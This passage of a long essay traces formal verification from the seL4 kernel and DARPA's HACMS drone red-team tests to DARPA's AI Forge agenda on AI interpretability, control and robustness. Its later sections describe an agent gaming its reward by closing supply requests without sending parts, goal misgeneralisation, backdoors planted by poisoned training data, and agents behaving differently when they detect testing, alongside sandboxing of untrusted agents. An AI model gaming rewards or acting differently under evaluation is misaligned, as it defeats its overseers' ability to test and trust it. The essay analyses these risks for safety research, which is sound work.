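Because the kernel contained the damage, the team did not have to prove everything aboard the aircraft. The helicopter's mission computer had 87,000 lines of C++ when the programme began. In the first phase, engineers put seL4 underneath this software and its existing Linux system. In the second, they rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory and added better authentication, and in the third, they replaced parts of the flight control software. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher calls this a "cyber-retrofit", by analogy with strengthening an old building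 against earthquakes. Many Orange Book products had failed because their makers generally had to design the whole system around security, and retrofitting was a practical way to avoid this.

### The red team's results

DARPA hired professional penetration testers as a red team. The testers had the source code and design documents and attended design meetings. They had six weeks for the baseline test and another six after each of the first two phases.

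| Test | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Attack the original aircraft remotely | They took control of both |
| Phase 1 | Attack the rebuilt quadcopter remotely | No break-in |
| Phase 2 | Attack both aircraft remotely, then start with root access to the camera partition | No break-in, and no escape from the partition |
| Phase 3 | Attack from aboard, for example through a maintenance device or a malicious camera | No exploitable flaws found in the rebuilt software |

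In the baseline test, the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the aircraft themselves. The red team also broke into the helicopter within an hour, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could, by exploiting memory errors and bad settings in other suppliers' software.

In the second phase, the red team attacked the flying quadcopter from inside its camera partition. They destroyed the camera application, but everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working. DARPA says it repeated the test on the helicopter with two pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how it flew. This was evidence against the old objection that verified software was too slow for real work.

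In the third phase, the team assumed that the enemy might have an agent among the maintenance staff or have tampered with a part before delivery. In one flight test, an infected device in the helicopter's USB socket tried to disable the camera. In another, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed. The engineers had added a verified monitor that overrode other commands if the helicopter was about to leave its permitted area.

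These results are impressive, but the comparison with the baseline overstates what proof achieved. The original quadcopter had no encryption on its radio link, and ordinary encryption would have stopped some of the baseline attacks without any proof. HACMS changed the encryption, the programming language, the operating system and the division into components all at once. In a fairer test, the red team would also have attacked a second quadcopter with the same encryption and partitions but unverified code.

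The root-access test is better evidence, because encryption does little to stop an attacker who is already aboard. But a carefully written kernel without a proof might also have held out for six weeks. As Anderson's panel had pointed out, a red team's failure does not show that a system is secure. The testers were most useful in looking for routes the proofs did not cover, such as a bad setting or a forgotten connection.

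In August 2021, DARPA invited anyone at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, to attack the quadcopter. Attackers could do what they liked to the camera software, but nobody reached the controls, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The event opened the test to people DARPA had not chosen. However, the convention lasted only a few days, much less time than the red team had, and flight safety rules kept the quadcopter on the ground.

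### What "unhackable" cannot mean

WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code* described key parts of the helicopter's computer system as "unhackable with existing technology". The red team was more careful, saying in its final report that the vehicles were resilient against "most forms of attack" and that it had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed.

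Much of the software was unverified. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof, because the hardware required it. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of Trusted Build was also unverified, even though the separation between components depended on the settings it produced. The team had proved correct only the code that Trusted Build generated to pass messages between components on seL4.

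Other attacks were outside the specification. Anyone can jam a radio, so the team could not promise that orders would arrive. They could only specify what the aircraft should do if the link failed. They also could not protect against an attacker who had stolen an operator's identity. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user could give any command, including one to crash the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user could do with a military drone. The monitor that kept the aircraft within its permitted area limited this somewhat, but its purpose was to contain faults and intruders. The proofs did not cover whether an order was a good one. They were mainly about whether the aircraft obeyed the right person, which a military customer had good reason to care about.

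The proofs also assumed that the hardware behaved as its manual described. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory locations so often that neighbouring bits change, which can compromise even a correct kernel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, lists other gaps in the kernel's verification. The proofs still apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, as in 2009. They do not rule out leaks through timing, a problem kernel designers have faced since the 1970s. They also do not yet cover a newer version of the kernel that guarantees processor time to urgent tasks, though Heiser expects that proof in 2027.

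Such assumptions do fail in practice. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his team had found by feeding random programs to C compilers. A few were in CompCert, the verified compiler, in a part not yet verified and in its description of the hardware. After six years of processor time, the team had found no error in the verified part that made it produce wrong code, although every other compiler they tested had such errors. This is unusually strong evidence for formal verification, because the proved and unproved parts of one product went through the same test and the faults were in the unproved parts.

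### What the money added

Other sponsors had funded the proofs of seL4 and CompCert before HACMS began, taking on much of the scientific risk. Fisher and colleagues say these two projects were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme, because they gave the agency some confidence that the work could succeed.

The main effect of DARPA's funding was to combine separate achievements in aircraft that flew. Before HACMS, a customer could have a verified kernel but would have had to work out how to build a helicopter's software around it. The programme put specialists in kernels, programming languages and system models on one team with an aircraft manufacturer. The team produced Ivory and several other tools, extended seL4, and released the aircraft project's models, software and tools as open source.

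Probably no one else would have paid for this at the time. Boeing had little reason to fund a new approach to security while its engineers believed the helicopter was already secure. The red team's first test changed their minds. The test also gave DARPA something to show officials who would not read a proof. CBS broadcast a demonstration on *60 Minutes* in 2015, and the Secretary of Defense spoke publicly about the programme later that year.

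Boeing's engineers also learned to use the methods, although programmers' trouble with formal specifications had held back earlier projects. The engineers made all the changes to the helicopter's software, and they came from the company's defence business as well as its research laboratory. But they were a small group at one large contractor, and the tools' inventors were available to help.

### From demonstration to use

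During the third phase, DARPA paid for studies of how the methods might work on other military equipment, including ground robots, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some also produced a working demonstration on part of the system. The agency says it has since applied the tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. *Security Hardened Cyber Components for Nuclear Power Plants* (Franusich, 2016) describes a spin-off for nuclear power plants, funded by the US Department of Energy, that reached the proof-of-concept stage.

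The programme's managers hoped that military agencies would start demanding proofs when they bought equipment. Companies would then have to learn the methods to win contracts, and could later use them for civilian products such as insulin pumps. According to Fisher, the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act directed the Department of Defense to study HACMS and similar methods. This fell well short of making proofs a condition of purchase, and the Orange Book had shown that buyers could waive even a formal requirement.

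In December 2023 DARPA gave HACMS its Game Changer award, for the programme that looked most important ten years on. Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award* reports that the agency presented it to the three former managers. One of them, Kathleen Fisher, by then directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office. The award shows that HACMS had a strong reputation inside the agency, but it is weak evidence of the programme's effect elsewhere.

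The use of seL4 is more informative. Heiser says the kernel now runs in national security systems and in electric cars from NIO, a Chinese manufacturer, starting with a model launched in 2024. NIO had no part in HACMS, but seL4 has been open source since 2014, so anyone could build on it, including companies in countries that the Pentagon regards as rivals. In the 1980s, by contrast, export controls made it hard to sell a highly rated American system even to a NATO ally.

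Heiser also admits that seL4 is hard to use. It has no file system, networking or device drivers, so customers have to build these or get them elsewhere. Most successful products have come from companies that worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several graduates of the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where he teaches. More complete operating systems based on seL4 have recently appeared, which should help. But for more than a decade after the proof, a shortage of people who knew how to use seL4 held back its adoption.

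American weapons had not become generally secure in the meantime. Cofer (2024), in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, quotes a report by congressional auditors that testers had used relatively simple tools to take control of weapon systems under development. The causes included poor password management and unencrypted communications. Fixing these faults does not require expensive formal proofs, so part of the problem was that the Pentagon had not yet got its contractors to take basic security measures.

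### The seL4 group loses its home

In May 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, which had absorbed NICTA, decided to disband the group that had built the kernel, despite its success. A CSIRO spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* called formal methods "a mature area of technology" that now had good support elsewhere. CSIRO's chief executive later gave a more commercial explanation, reported in InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*. He said the group's technology had gone into two billion mobile devices but brought in no continuing royalties.

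Gernot Heiser, who founded the group, responded on his blog in *"Trustworthy Systems Research is Done" – Are You Kidding, CSIRO?* (2021). He accepted that the kernel was ready for use but listed unfinished research, including proofs for multicore processors and protection against timing leaks. The US Air Force was helping to fund the timing work, and CSIRO had returned the Air Force's money. Heiser was defending his own group, but he was right about the unfinished research, since both gaps remained in 2026.

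UNSW agreed to support the group for the rest of the year, and by July it had moved there. The Australian Research Council also continued to fund some of its proofs. Support from a foreign military sponsor had brought the group recognition, but the group still needed an employer willing to pay for staff between projects. CSIRO's reasoning also illustrates a risk of success, since an administrator can easily conclude that somebody else will maintain a result once it is famous and freely available.

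DARPA soon became an important sponsor again. The kernel's creators now work on a project in PROVERS, a DARPA programme to make proofs easier to write and maintain. Heiser leads the UNSW part, and other members of the original team work on it through a company called Proofcraft.

### PROVERS and the cost of keeping a proof

DARPA (2023) announced PROVERS in March of that year, saying that advances in formal methods indicated a "tipping point". Raymond Richards, the last of the three HACMS managers, had used the same phrase at the time of the DEF CON trial in 2021. But in 2024 Cofer still described formal methods as hard for defence contractors to adopt, because they had trouble recruiting people who knew how to use them and because the tools were fragile and did not fit the way their programmers worked.

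PROVERS is meant to address these problems. According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, the programme runs for 42 months and aims to give ordinary software engineers tools they can use without special training. It includes a red team, as HACMS did, and a separate research centre to measure the results. Cost is a large part of the difficulty because, as the seL4 team found, changing the program can mean redoing much of the proof. Heiser says the kernel's proofs have grown to well over a million lines.

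Cofer's team is trying to separate the parts of the seL4 proof that depend on a particular processor from those that don't, so that people can reuse most of the proof on new hardware. The University of Kansas is working on AI tools that repair broken proofs. The team will try its methods on the mission computer of a small, tube-launched Army drone that may carry weapons or sensors. BAE Systems has a separate $6 million contract, according to ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024).

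PROVERS also pairs an open test vehicle with a restricted one. But DARPA said in its *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) that if a team's second-phase vehicle was classified, the people building the tools would need security clearances before the agency awarded the contract. This could rule out many foreign researchers, who have contributed a great deal to the field.

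### Can AI write the proofs?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He attributed its rarity to the difficulty and labour of writing proofs, so software that could write them would remove the main obstacle. AI is unusually well suited to this job because a theorem prover checks every step. An invalid proof wastes some computing time, but a sound checker will reject it.

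The best evidence on seL4 itself comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small language model on individual steps from existing proofs. Given what remains to be proved, the model suggests several next steps. The Isabelle theorem prover tries each one, and the system repairs some that fail. Other tools look for counterexamples, so the system can abandon any line of argument that has led to a false statement. It continues from the most promising position until it finds a proof or gives up, and as a last resort it runs an older automatic prover to try to finish the proof.

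This system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. An earlier effort with a different trained model proved 88 out of 1,077, or about 8 per cent. Experts who worked with the new system spent an average of 71.1 per cent less effort writing proofs. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, failed to prove the one theorem that the researchers used as an illustration, partly because they cited lemmas that did not exist. That is weak evidence about what AI can do now, since it concerns a single theorem and newer models have replaced both.

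The same saving across all of seL4 would cut the 11 person-years of proof-specific work to a little over three, but that estimate is probably too optimistic. Every theorem in the benchmark came from a finished project, in which experts had already found the right invariants, stated the lemmas in a useful order and written the specification, so the new system only had to find the proofs. Difficult proofs also take up a disproportionate share of an expert's time, so proving three-quarters of the theorems saves less than that share of the work.

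Larger systems are also harder to verify. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work. Dividing a system into ten equal, independent parts might in theory cut the total work to a tenth, but real parts depend on one another, so the saving would be smaller. Still, this helps explain why his group now builds operating systems from very small components, many with fewer than 500 lines of code, that automatic tools may be able to verify one at a time.

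*The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tobias Philipp had an AI coding agent write both a program and what an automatic prover needed to check it. Philipp supervised the agent but wrote none of the code. The agent produced 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and a messaging program, in SPARK, the language Praxis had used for Tokeneer. The prover confirmed 49,280 statements about the code. Vaughan reports that supervising the agent cost between a twentieth and a fortieth as much as verifying such software by hand.

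Even so, the proofs missed several critical defects. For example, if nobody has specified that a program must reject an expired certificate, a program that accepts one can pass every check. AI may also help people write better specifications, but a prover can't check whether a specification describes what people actually need. As proofs take less work, more of the remaining effort will go into deciding what the system should do, which still requires people who understand how it will be used.

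## 2025–2026: alignment research is funded as national security

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a policy paper on keeping the United States ahead in AI. In one sentence, it called for a research programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which became AI Forge. DARPA was to lead the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office at NIST that tests AI models.

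A month before the plan, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argued that businesses and government agencies needed confidence in AI tools before the country could benefit from them, and that research would have to provide that confidence. Anderson's panel made much the same argument about the Air Force's shared computers in 1972.

### Fifteen challenges

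In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop for eight companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. It published the resulting research agenda, *AI Forge*, in June. The agenda sets out fifteen challenges, five in each of three areas, and DARPA plans to revise them every six months. DARPA's account of the workshop does not mention university researchers, although universities will do the work. Anderson had complained that ARPA let researchers pursue whatever interested them. This time companies and future users agreed on the questions before academics applied to answer them.

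The interpretability challenges begin with finding what causes a model's answers. Suppose a model labels a vehicle in a satellite picture as a tank, and researchers find that an internal signal that responds to snow was strong at the time. To test whether this is more than a correlation, they can replace the signal with its value from a snow-free picture and leave everything else unchanged. If the label changes to "truck", the snow helped cause the original answer, and the model may fail in summer. DARPA wants tests like this to work on large models and to predict failures.

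Another challenge is to explain failures from behaviour alone, because operators often cannot look inside the model. For example, an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, might misread a supplier's name and cause a shortage three weeks later. Investigators would have to work out which of thousands of steps led to the shortage. DARPA also wants software to produce explanations automatically, since experts cannot study every model by hand. It warns that such software could produce fluent but wrong explanations, which might be worse than none because people would trust the model more.

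Frontier models learn from huge collections of internet text, and DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that nobody has tampered with that text. Even a small, fixed number of malicious files could plant a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular situation arises. In its robustness challenges, DARPA therefore asks researchers to limit how much harm bad data can do, instead of assuming that someone can find and remove it all. Other challenges deal with attackers who learn from repeated attempts, and with groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members.

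### Would companies do this anyway?

DARPA says these problems need public money because they "lack immediate commercial payoff" and private companies have therefore underfunded them. The programme's manager, Marge (2026), wrote in *Frontier AI for National Security*, his slides for a conference that August, that "the market will not solve this organically". NSF gives the same reason for public funding.

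This is more convincing for some of the challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an agent that can handle documents at several levels of classification without mixing them up. But almost any company selling agents would like to confine them, stop them when they go wrong, and test them in ways that predict how they will behave for customers. Frontier companies also do their own interpretability research. Eight of them came to the workshop, which suggests they saw some value in the subject, although they may have come mainly because the government is a large customer. DARPA tells companies that taking part will add to their credibility in national security and let them help shape how people verify the next generation of AI systems.

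DARPA's full argument is more modest than the slogan. The agency hopes to reduce the risk of difficult research until companies find it worth investing in, much as Walker had hoped to do for trusted systems with a few demonstrations. It does not want to duplicate commercial work. On this view, the market's failure is temporary, and the funding succeeds if companies take over the research.

DARPA's stated hypothesis for the programme is that early, shared research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Safety and adoption often go together, since an official has good reason to reject a system that nobody understands. But they can also conflict. If a research team showed that a certain kind of agent could not be made dependable, the result would be very useful for safety but should slow that agent's adoption.

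*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people are using talk of an AI arms race with China to justify abandoning the risk frameworks long used in defence to judge safety-critical systems. Most of DARPA's AI Forge does not fit that description. Several of its challenges call for evidence that certification officials could use to reject a system. The challenge on continual learning fits better. It concerns models that keep learning while in use, which gives an enemy a constant opportunity to feed them bad data. Researchers may make such models safer, but DARPA already "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks.

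### Alignment under other names

The control challenges share much of their vocabulary with alignment research. DARPA writes that many AI failures are "failures of intent" rather than software bugs in the usual sense, and it distinguishes two ways they arise.

Suppose an army uses an AI agent to handle requests for spare parts. Its developers want units to get the parts they need, but they reward the agent for every request it closes. It learns to close requests without sending anything. This is goal misspecification, because the developers rewarded the wrong thing. A software proof has a similar weakness when its specification leaves out something important, since the system can do what its makers wrote down without doing what they wanted.

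Now suppose the developers correct the reward, so that it rewards the agent only for getting a part to the unit that needs it most. In every training exercise, the neediest unit also sent the most messages, so the agent learned to serve whichever unit sent the most. If the neediest unit loses its radio in a real war, the agent will keep delivering parts efficiently, but to the wrong units. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was correct but the agent learned a goal that matched it only during training.

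DARPA defines goal misgeneralisation more loosely, as a capability that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually mean that the agent keeps its capability but pursues the wrong goal. The distinction affects what a project should look for. People would soon notice an agent that had forgotten how to plan a delivery, but the army's agent might look excellent on every chart until somebody checked on the silent unit.

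DARPA also cites internal misalignment, in which an agent's learned goals diverge from its operator's intentions, as a reason to confine agents. It asks researchers designing the confinement to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy. DARPA defines AI control broadly, but this part of the agenda is close to the narrower meaning that some researchers give the term.

Another challenge concerns evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. Even without this problem, rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose testers give an agent *n* independent tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

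(1 − *p*)^*n*.

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. They would need about three million clean tests to show that it fails less than once in a million. An agent that failed once in a million tasks and handled 10,000 a day would still fail about every 100 days, and a single failure in military use might kill people.

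The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. If it can tell the two apart and behaves differently in tests, even three million clean tests may reveal little about how it will behave afterwards. Peters warned in 1967 that a shared computer might be running hostile programs, and evaluators of AI agents have to consider that the agent they are testing might be hostile.

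DARPA wants tests that change over time and deliberately disturb the agent's surroundings, red teams that look for deception and drifting goals, and better estimates of rare catastrophes. It presents these as evidence for "mission assurance," a phrase used earlier to justify spending on secure computers. The phrase now appears in the title of a challenge about whether AI agents behave differently when people are watching.

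### Whose intent?

Throughout the agenda, DARPA measures an AI system against "operator intent". It wants models that notice the limits of their competence, stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, and change course when their orders change. Alignment researchers study similar behaviour under the name corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction. A civilian company or a hospital would also want most of these behaviours.

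But the agenda doesn't cover how to decide whose intent counts. If a regional commander orders the agent to send every spare part to his own units, and headquarters has told it to share them out, both could claim to be its operator. An agent that stops to ask for guidance would still have to know which of them to ask. The company that built the underlying model may also have trained it to refuse certain tasks, and civilians near the depot may need some of the same supplies.

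DARPA's challenges also do not cover when an AI system should refuse. In the challenge on steerable models, the agent may hold back because it is uncertain or because circumstances have changed, but not because an order it understands is wrong. On a broad view of alignment, refusing a wrong order is one of the most important cases.

Defence officials could answer that the law and the chain of command already settle whose orders count, and that engineers should not reopen the question. Cofer and colleagues similarly assumed that an authorised user of the HACMS aircraft could give any command. That assumption is a reasonable way to limit a research project, but it becomes harder to defend as systems get faster, and DARPA expects some of them to act at a pace beyond traditional human oversight. Somebody would then have to turn the law and the chain of command into instructions beforehand, because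 there would be no time to consult a lawyer or a superior officer.

DARPA also gives some consideration to other people's interests. It lists protecting individuals' privacy among the requirements of national security, and it wants to stop automated scientific systems from causing physical or digital harm. But the overall aim is AI that is reliable and "aligned with our national security interests". Methods developed for that purpose could still serve people with wider aims, because a technique that revealed what an agent was trying to do would be just as useful to someone who wanted the agent to have different goals.

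### The sandbox and the security kernel

The closest technical link with the 1970s is the challenge on sandboxes, restricted environments where a program can run without harming anything outside. DARPA asks for sandboxes that are "provably secure-by-construction" and that stop an agent from leaking information between classification levels. Anderson's panel wanted a security kernel to do much the same for ordinary programs.

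Earlier research on seL4 should help here, because its proofs assume nothing about how user programs behave. They still apply when the program is an AI agent with goals of its own. The kernel blocks the agent from using any file or network link it has no permission to use, however clever the agent is, so researchers can confine it in this way without understanding it.

People want agents to do tasks that are hard to confine. Suppose Alice, who has a top-secret clearance, asks an agent to help run the base. It reads the war plan and learns that 2,000 extra soldiers will arrive on Thursday. It also has to tell the canteen, whose staff have no clearance, how much soup to make. The *-property would stop it from writing to the canteen's file while the plan was open, so the canteen wouldn't make enough. If the agent does order the right amount, it leaks the secret without copying any of the plan's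 text, because anyone who reads the order can guess from the amount that troops are coming.

Ware's task force saw a simpler version of this in the 1960s, when it noted that a calculation might produce a result with a different sensitivity from its inputs. Agents will constantly produce such results in ordinary language. A proof can show that information moves only through approved channels, but it can't by itself establish what an agent should be allowed to send through them.

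DARPA asks for containment "without degrading mission effectiveness" but accepts that checking every action in advance would often be too slow. It suggests that only high-stakes actions might need prior approval, while people or software check the rest afterwards or by sampling. This is probably sensible, but it depends on correctly identifying the high-stakes actions. DARPA asks for a guarantee of containment at the start of the challenge and for "the strongest possible evidence of security" at the end. Applicants will need to know which it wants, just as the companies that argued over Autodin II needed to know what counted as a formal specification.

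### From fifteen challenges to nine

By November 2026 DARPA had replaced the fifteen challenges with nine and added a fourth area, AI assurance. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, lists the new agenda.

| Area | Subjects in June 2026 | Subjects in the revised agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes inside a model; failures that build up over many steps; automated explanations; explaining agents; evaluating AI's scientific work | Predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
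| AI control | Steerable models; records of where each component came from; sandboxes; correcting agents while they run; tests that predict performance | Keeping agents within authorised bounds; checking that they stay steerable as objectives change; controlling AI that does research |
| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned training data; attackers who adapt; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; credible benchmarks | Protecting a mission against attackers who adapt; keeping AI secure and available after an attack |
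| AI assurance | None | Checking scientific results that go beyond human expertise; maintaining mission assurance over time |

Some of this is rearrangement. The June list already included evaluating AI's scientific work, under interpretability, where it fitted rather badly. The new challenge on AI that does research is a bigger change. In June, DARPA treated a misbehaving AI scientist as one possible use for a sandbox. Less than six months later, controlling such systems was a separate topic.

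In the assurance area, DARPA also usefully departs from the Orange Book by asking what would justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. An agent could be good enough for ordering spare parts but not for choosing targets, and the evidence for either use might no longer apply once its developer released a new version. An Orange Book evaluation gave a product one class and left buyers to work out whether that class suited their purpose. Windows NT's C2 rating, for example, did not cover networked machines.

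This could also make assurance labor-intensive. The seL4 team once needed about a person-year to repair its proofs after a small change, and frontier models change more often and more thoroughly than seL4 did. If officials have to assemble new evidence for each mission and each version, they may be tempted to waive the requirement, as buyers of secure computers did in the 1980s.

### The terms of the money

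AI Forge funds research through Project Ventures. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each project lasts twelve months, and its budget in the first cycle could not exceed $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Teams separately list the computing power and access to frontier models they need, so the budget understates what a project may receive. When DARPA consulted universities that June, in *AI Forge Program* (2026), it expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and anticipated several awards a year. Ten projects at the first-cycle limit would cost $15 million, about a third of 1 per cent of DARPA's budget.

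The length of the projects is more unusual than their cost. The Department of War also funds university teams through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* puts the average award at about $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year. An AI Forge team can spend money at the same rate, but for only one year. Even one phase of HACMS lasted 18 months. Short projects suit a field in which a model may be out of date within a year, and Marge contrasts them with rigid, multi-year government purchasing. They suit slow theoretical work much less well. Researchers can apply again in later cycles, but they cannot promise a doctoral student several years of support based on one award.

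Only American universities and military academies can apply. Each may submit one abstract of up to five pages per cycle, on one challenge. If a university sends several, evaluators read only the first that meets the requirements. A university with several strong AI groups must therefore choose between them before applying, although researchers can still join teams led from other universities. The limit spreads the opportunity widely, but it may exclude some of the best ideas from places where many people already work on alignment.

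Lead investigators and their co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads. DARPA must approve each of them, and each permanent resident, before the team presents its proposal in person. Many of the people who made formal verification practical could not have led such a project. The seL4 team worked in Australia, and researchers in Cambridge and Munich wrote the theorem prover it used.

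The publication rules are much more open than in the 1980s, when the government endorsed theorem provers and then put them under export controls. The projects count as fundamental research, a US government category for work whose results researchers ordinarily publish. DARPA expects teams to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, which lets almost anyone use and change it, and it told universities that would not share their intellectual property not to take part.

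There are some signs that later work might be less open. In June DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified research and controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that the government restricts without classifying. DARPA may just have wanted to know what they could do. But a team that developed a method on an open model might later want to test it on a military system, and the results could well be secret. HACMS and PROVERS dealt with the same problem by pairing an open vehicle with a restricted one.

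Riverside Research, a nonprofit, collects teams' abstracts and passes them to a governing council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-lead. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and chooses which receive awards. In the scheme Marge presented, frontier companies supply computing power and credits for using their models, while defence and intelligence agencies supply problems and realistic data. The sponsors include the armed services, US Cyber Command and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA.

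At the end of August 2026, the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The first cycle had closed to applications by then, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The number of institutions shows that universities want the money, but it will not be clear whether they can solve the problems until well after the first twelve-month projects have finished.

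CAISI, the programme's partner at NIST, has meanwhile become less independent. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Universities can still publish their own AI Forge results, but NIST is the natural place to turn those results into public standards, and an office that does not publish is badly placed to do that. The NSA's computer security centre also lost its independence within a few years of opening.

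### CLARA stays closer to proof

Most AI Forge projects will probably produce experimental evidence, but another DARPA programme, CLARA, follows the older formal-methods tradition more closely. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes CLARA's aim as combining prediction from data with reasoning from explicit rules, for uses such as military planning, supply chains and treating patients with several illnesses.

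In the medical case, a learned model might estimate from a patient's test results how likely she is to have kidney disease. A separate program would then apply written rules. One forbids drug A for anyone the model judges to have kidney disease, and another forbids giving drugs A and B together. The program can list the rules behind each recommendation, so a doctor can check each one. Researchers could also prove that the system will never recommend A and B together, whatever the model predicts. They would not need to understand the model, just as the HACMS team did not need to trust the camera software on its quadcopter.

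The proof would not cover the model's prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that the patient's kidneys are healthy, the system may recommend drug A and harm her while following every rule. A combination like this provides more safety when people can express more of the danger in rules and less depends on the learned model being right.

DARPA set a deadline of April 2026 for proposals. In the first phase, teams are to develop the theory and compare their systems with the best existing ones. In the second, they are to extend the approach to more kinds of AI and show that larger combinations work. DARPA pays them as they reach milestones, which include competing in hackathons to test whether their components work together. HACMS also did best at combining components, but its teams could start from a kernel that others had already verified, and no comparable component exists for a large learned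 model.

### Two British funders

British public bodies are paying for similar research without a military customer. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, runs the Alignment Project, which funds work on keeping advanced AI systems from acting against human intentions. The project is justified mainly by the danger to the public if such systems escape human control. It does not have to show that its results would make a weapon or intelligence system more dependable, so it can more easily fund work on risks that no particular user would pay to reduce.

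A civilian sponsor can still leave open the hardest question, that of which humans should decide. The phrase "human intentions" is no clearer on this than "operator intent". The difference between safety and security is also partly a matter of political fashion. The British government called its AI Security Institute the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled partly on DARPA, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will affect the world, for example when it helps to run a power grid. This goal is more ambitious than CLARA's rules and much closer to formal verification. However, ARIA has no armed service to buy the result. DARPA could put verified software on an Army truck and a Boeing helicopter because the Pentagon already bought such vehicles.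 ARIA's researchers have to persuade an electricity company, or another operator with its own budget and regulators, that a guarantee is worth paying for.

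## Whether the success of proof can carry over to learned systems

The seL4 team had to verify about 8,700 lines of C. Programmers had written every line for a reason, and the team had a specification of what the kernel must do. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and many agents, has billions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's output. Nobody chooses these numbers one by one, and there is no agreed specification of what it means for the model to act as intended.

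People do write the software that runs a model. It mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and a team could in principle prove that it does this correctly. But the same proof would apply to a model that gives good medical advice and one that gives deadly advice, because they differ in their parameters.

In about 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, interviewed several specialists in high-assurance software. Kathleen Fisher, then the manager of HACMS, said that existing programs are much harder to verify than programs written with verification in mind, because many of their invariants exist only in the programmer's head. Anyone who tries to verify such a program later may need a very long time to rediscover them. Gerwin Klein, who had led the seL4 proof, said he had heard verifying an existing program called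 "post-mortem verification". A trained model is an extreme case because no programmer ever had its invariants, if it has any, in mind.

### Proving something about a network

A neural network is still a mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites a large literature on algorithms for doing so, typically for specifications of a network's inputs and outputs.

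Suppose a tiny network controls an alarm. Its input *x* is the brightness of a light, from 0 to 1. Two units each output *x*, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The alarm rings if the result is above 0.5. Since the result is always zero, the alarm never rings.

A simple way to try to prove this is to calculate the range of each unit's output and combine the ranges. Each output is between 0 and 1, so the difference is between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to rule out the alarm, because the method doesn't account for the two units always giving the same output. If 1,000 such pairs contributed to the result, the calculated range would be −1,000 to 1,000, even though the true answer would still be zero.

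More exact methods can consider every combination of units being on or off. A network with 100 units can have up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Practical tools avoid checking most of them one by one, but large networks remain very hard to analyse exactly. However, someone who noticed that the two units always agree could prove the result in one line. Interpretability research might therefore make some proofs much easier by finding structure that a general method misses.

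The alarm also had a convenient specification, since "never above 0.5" is already a statement about a number.

### Access and honesty

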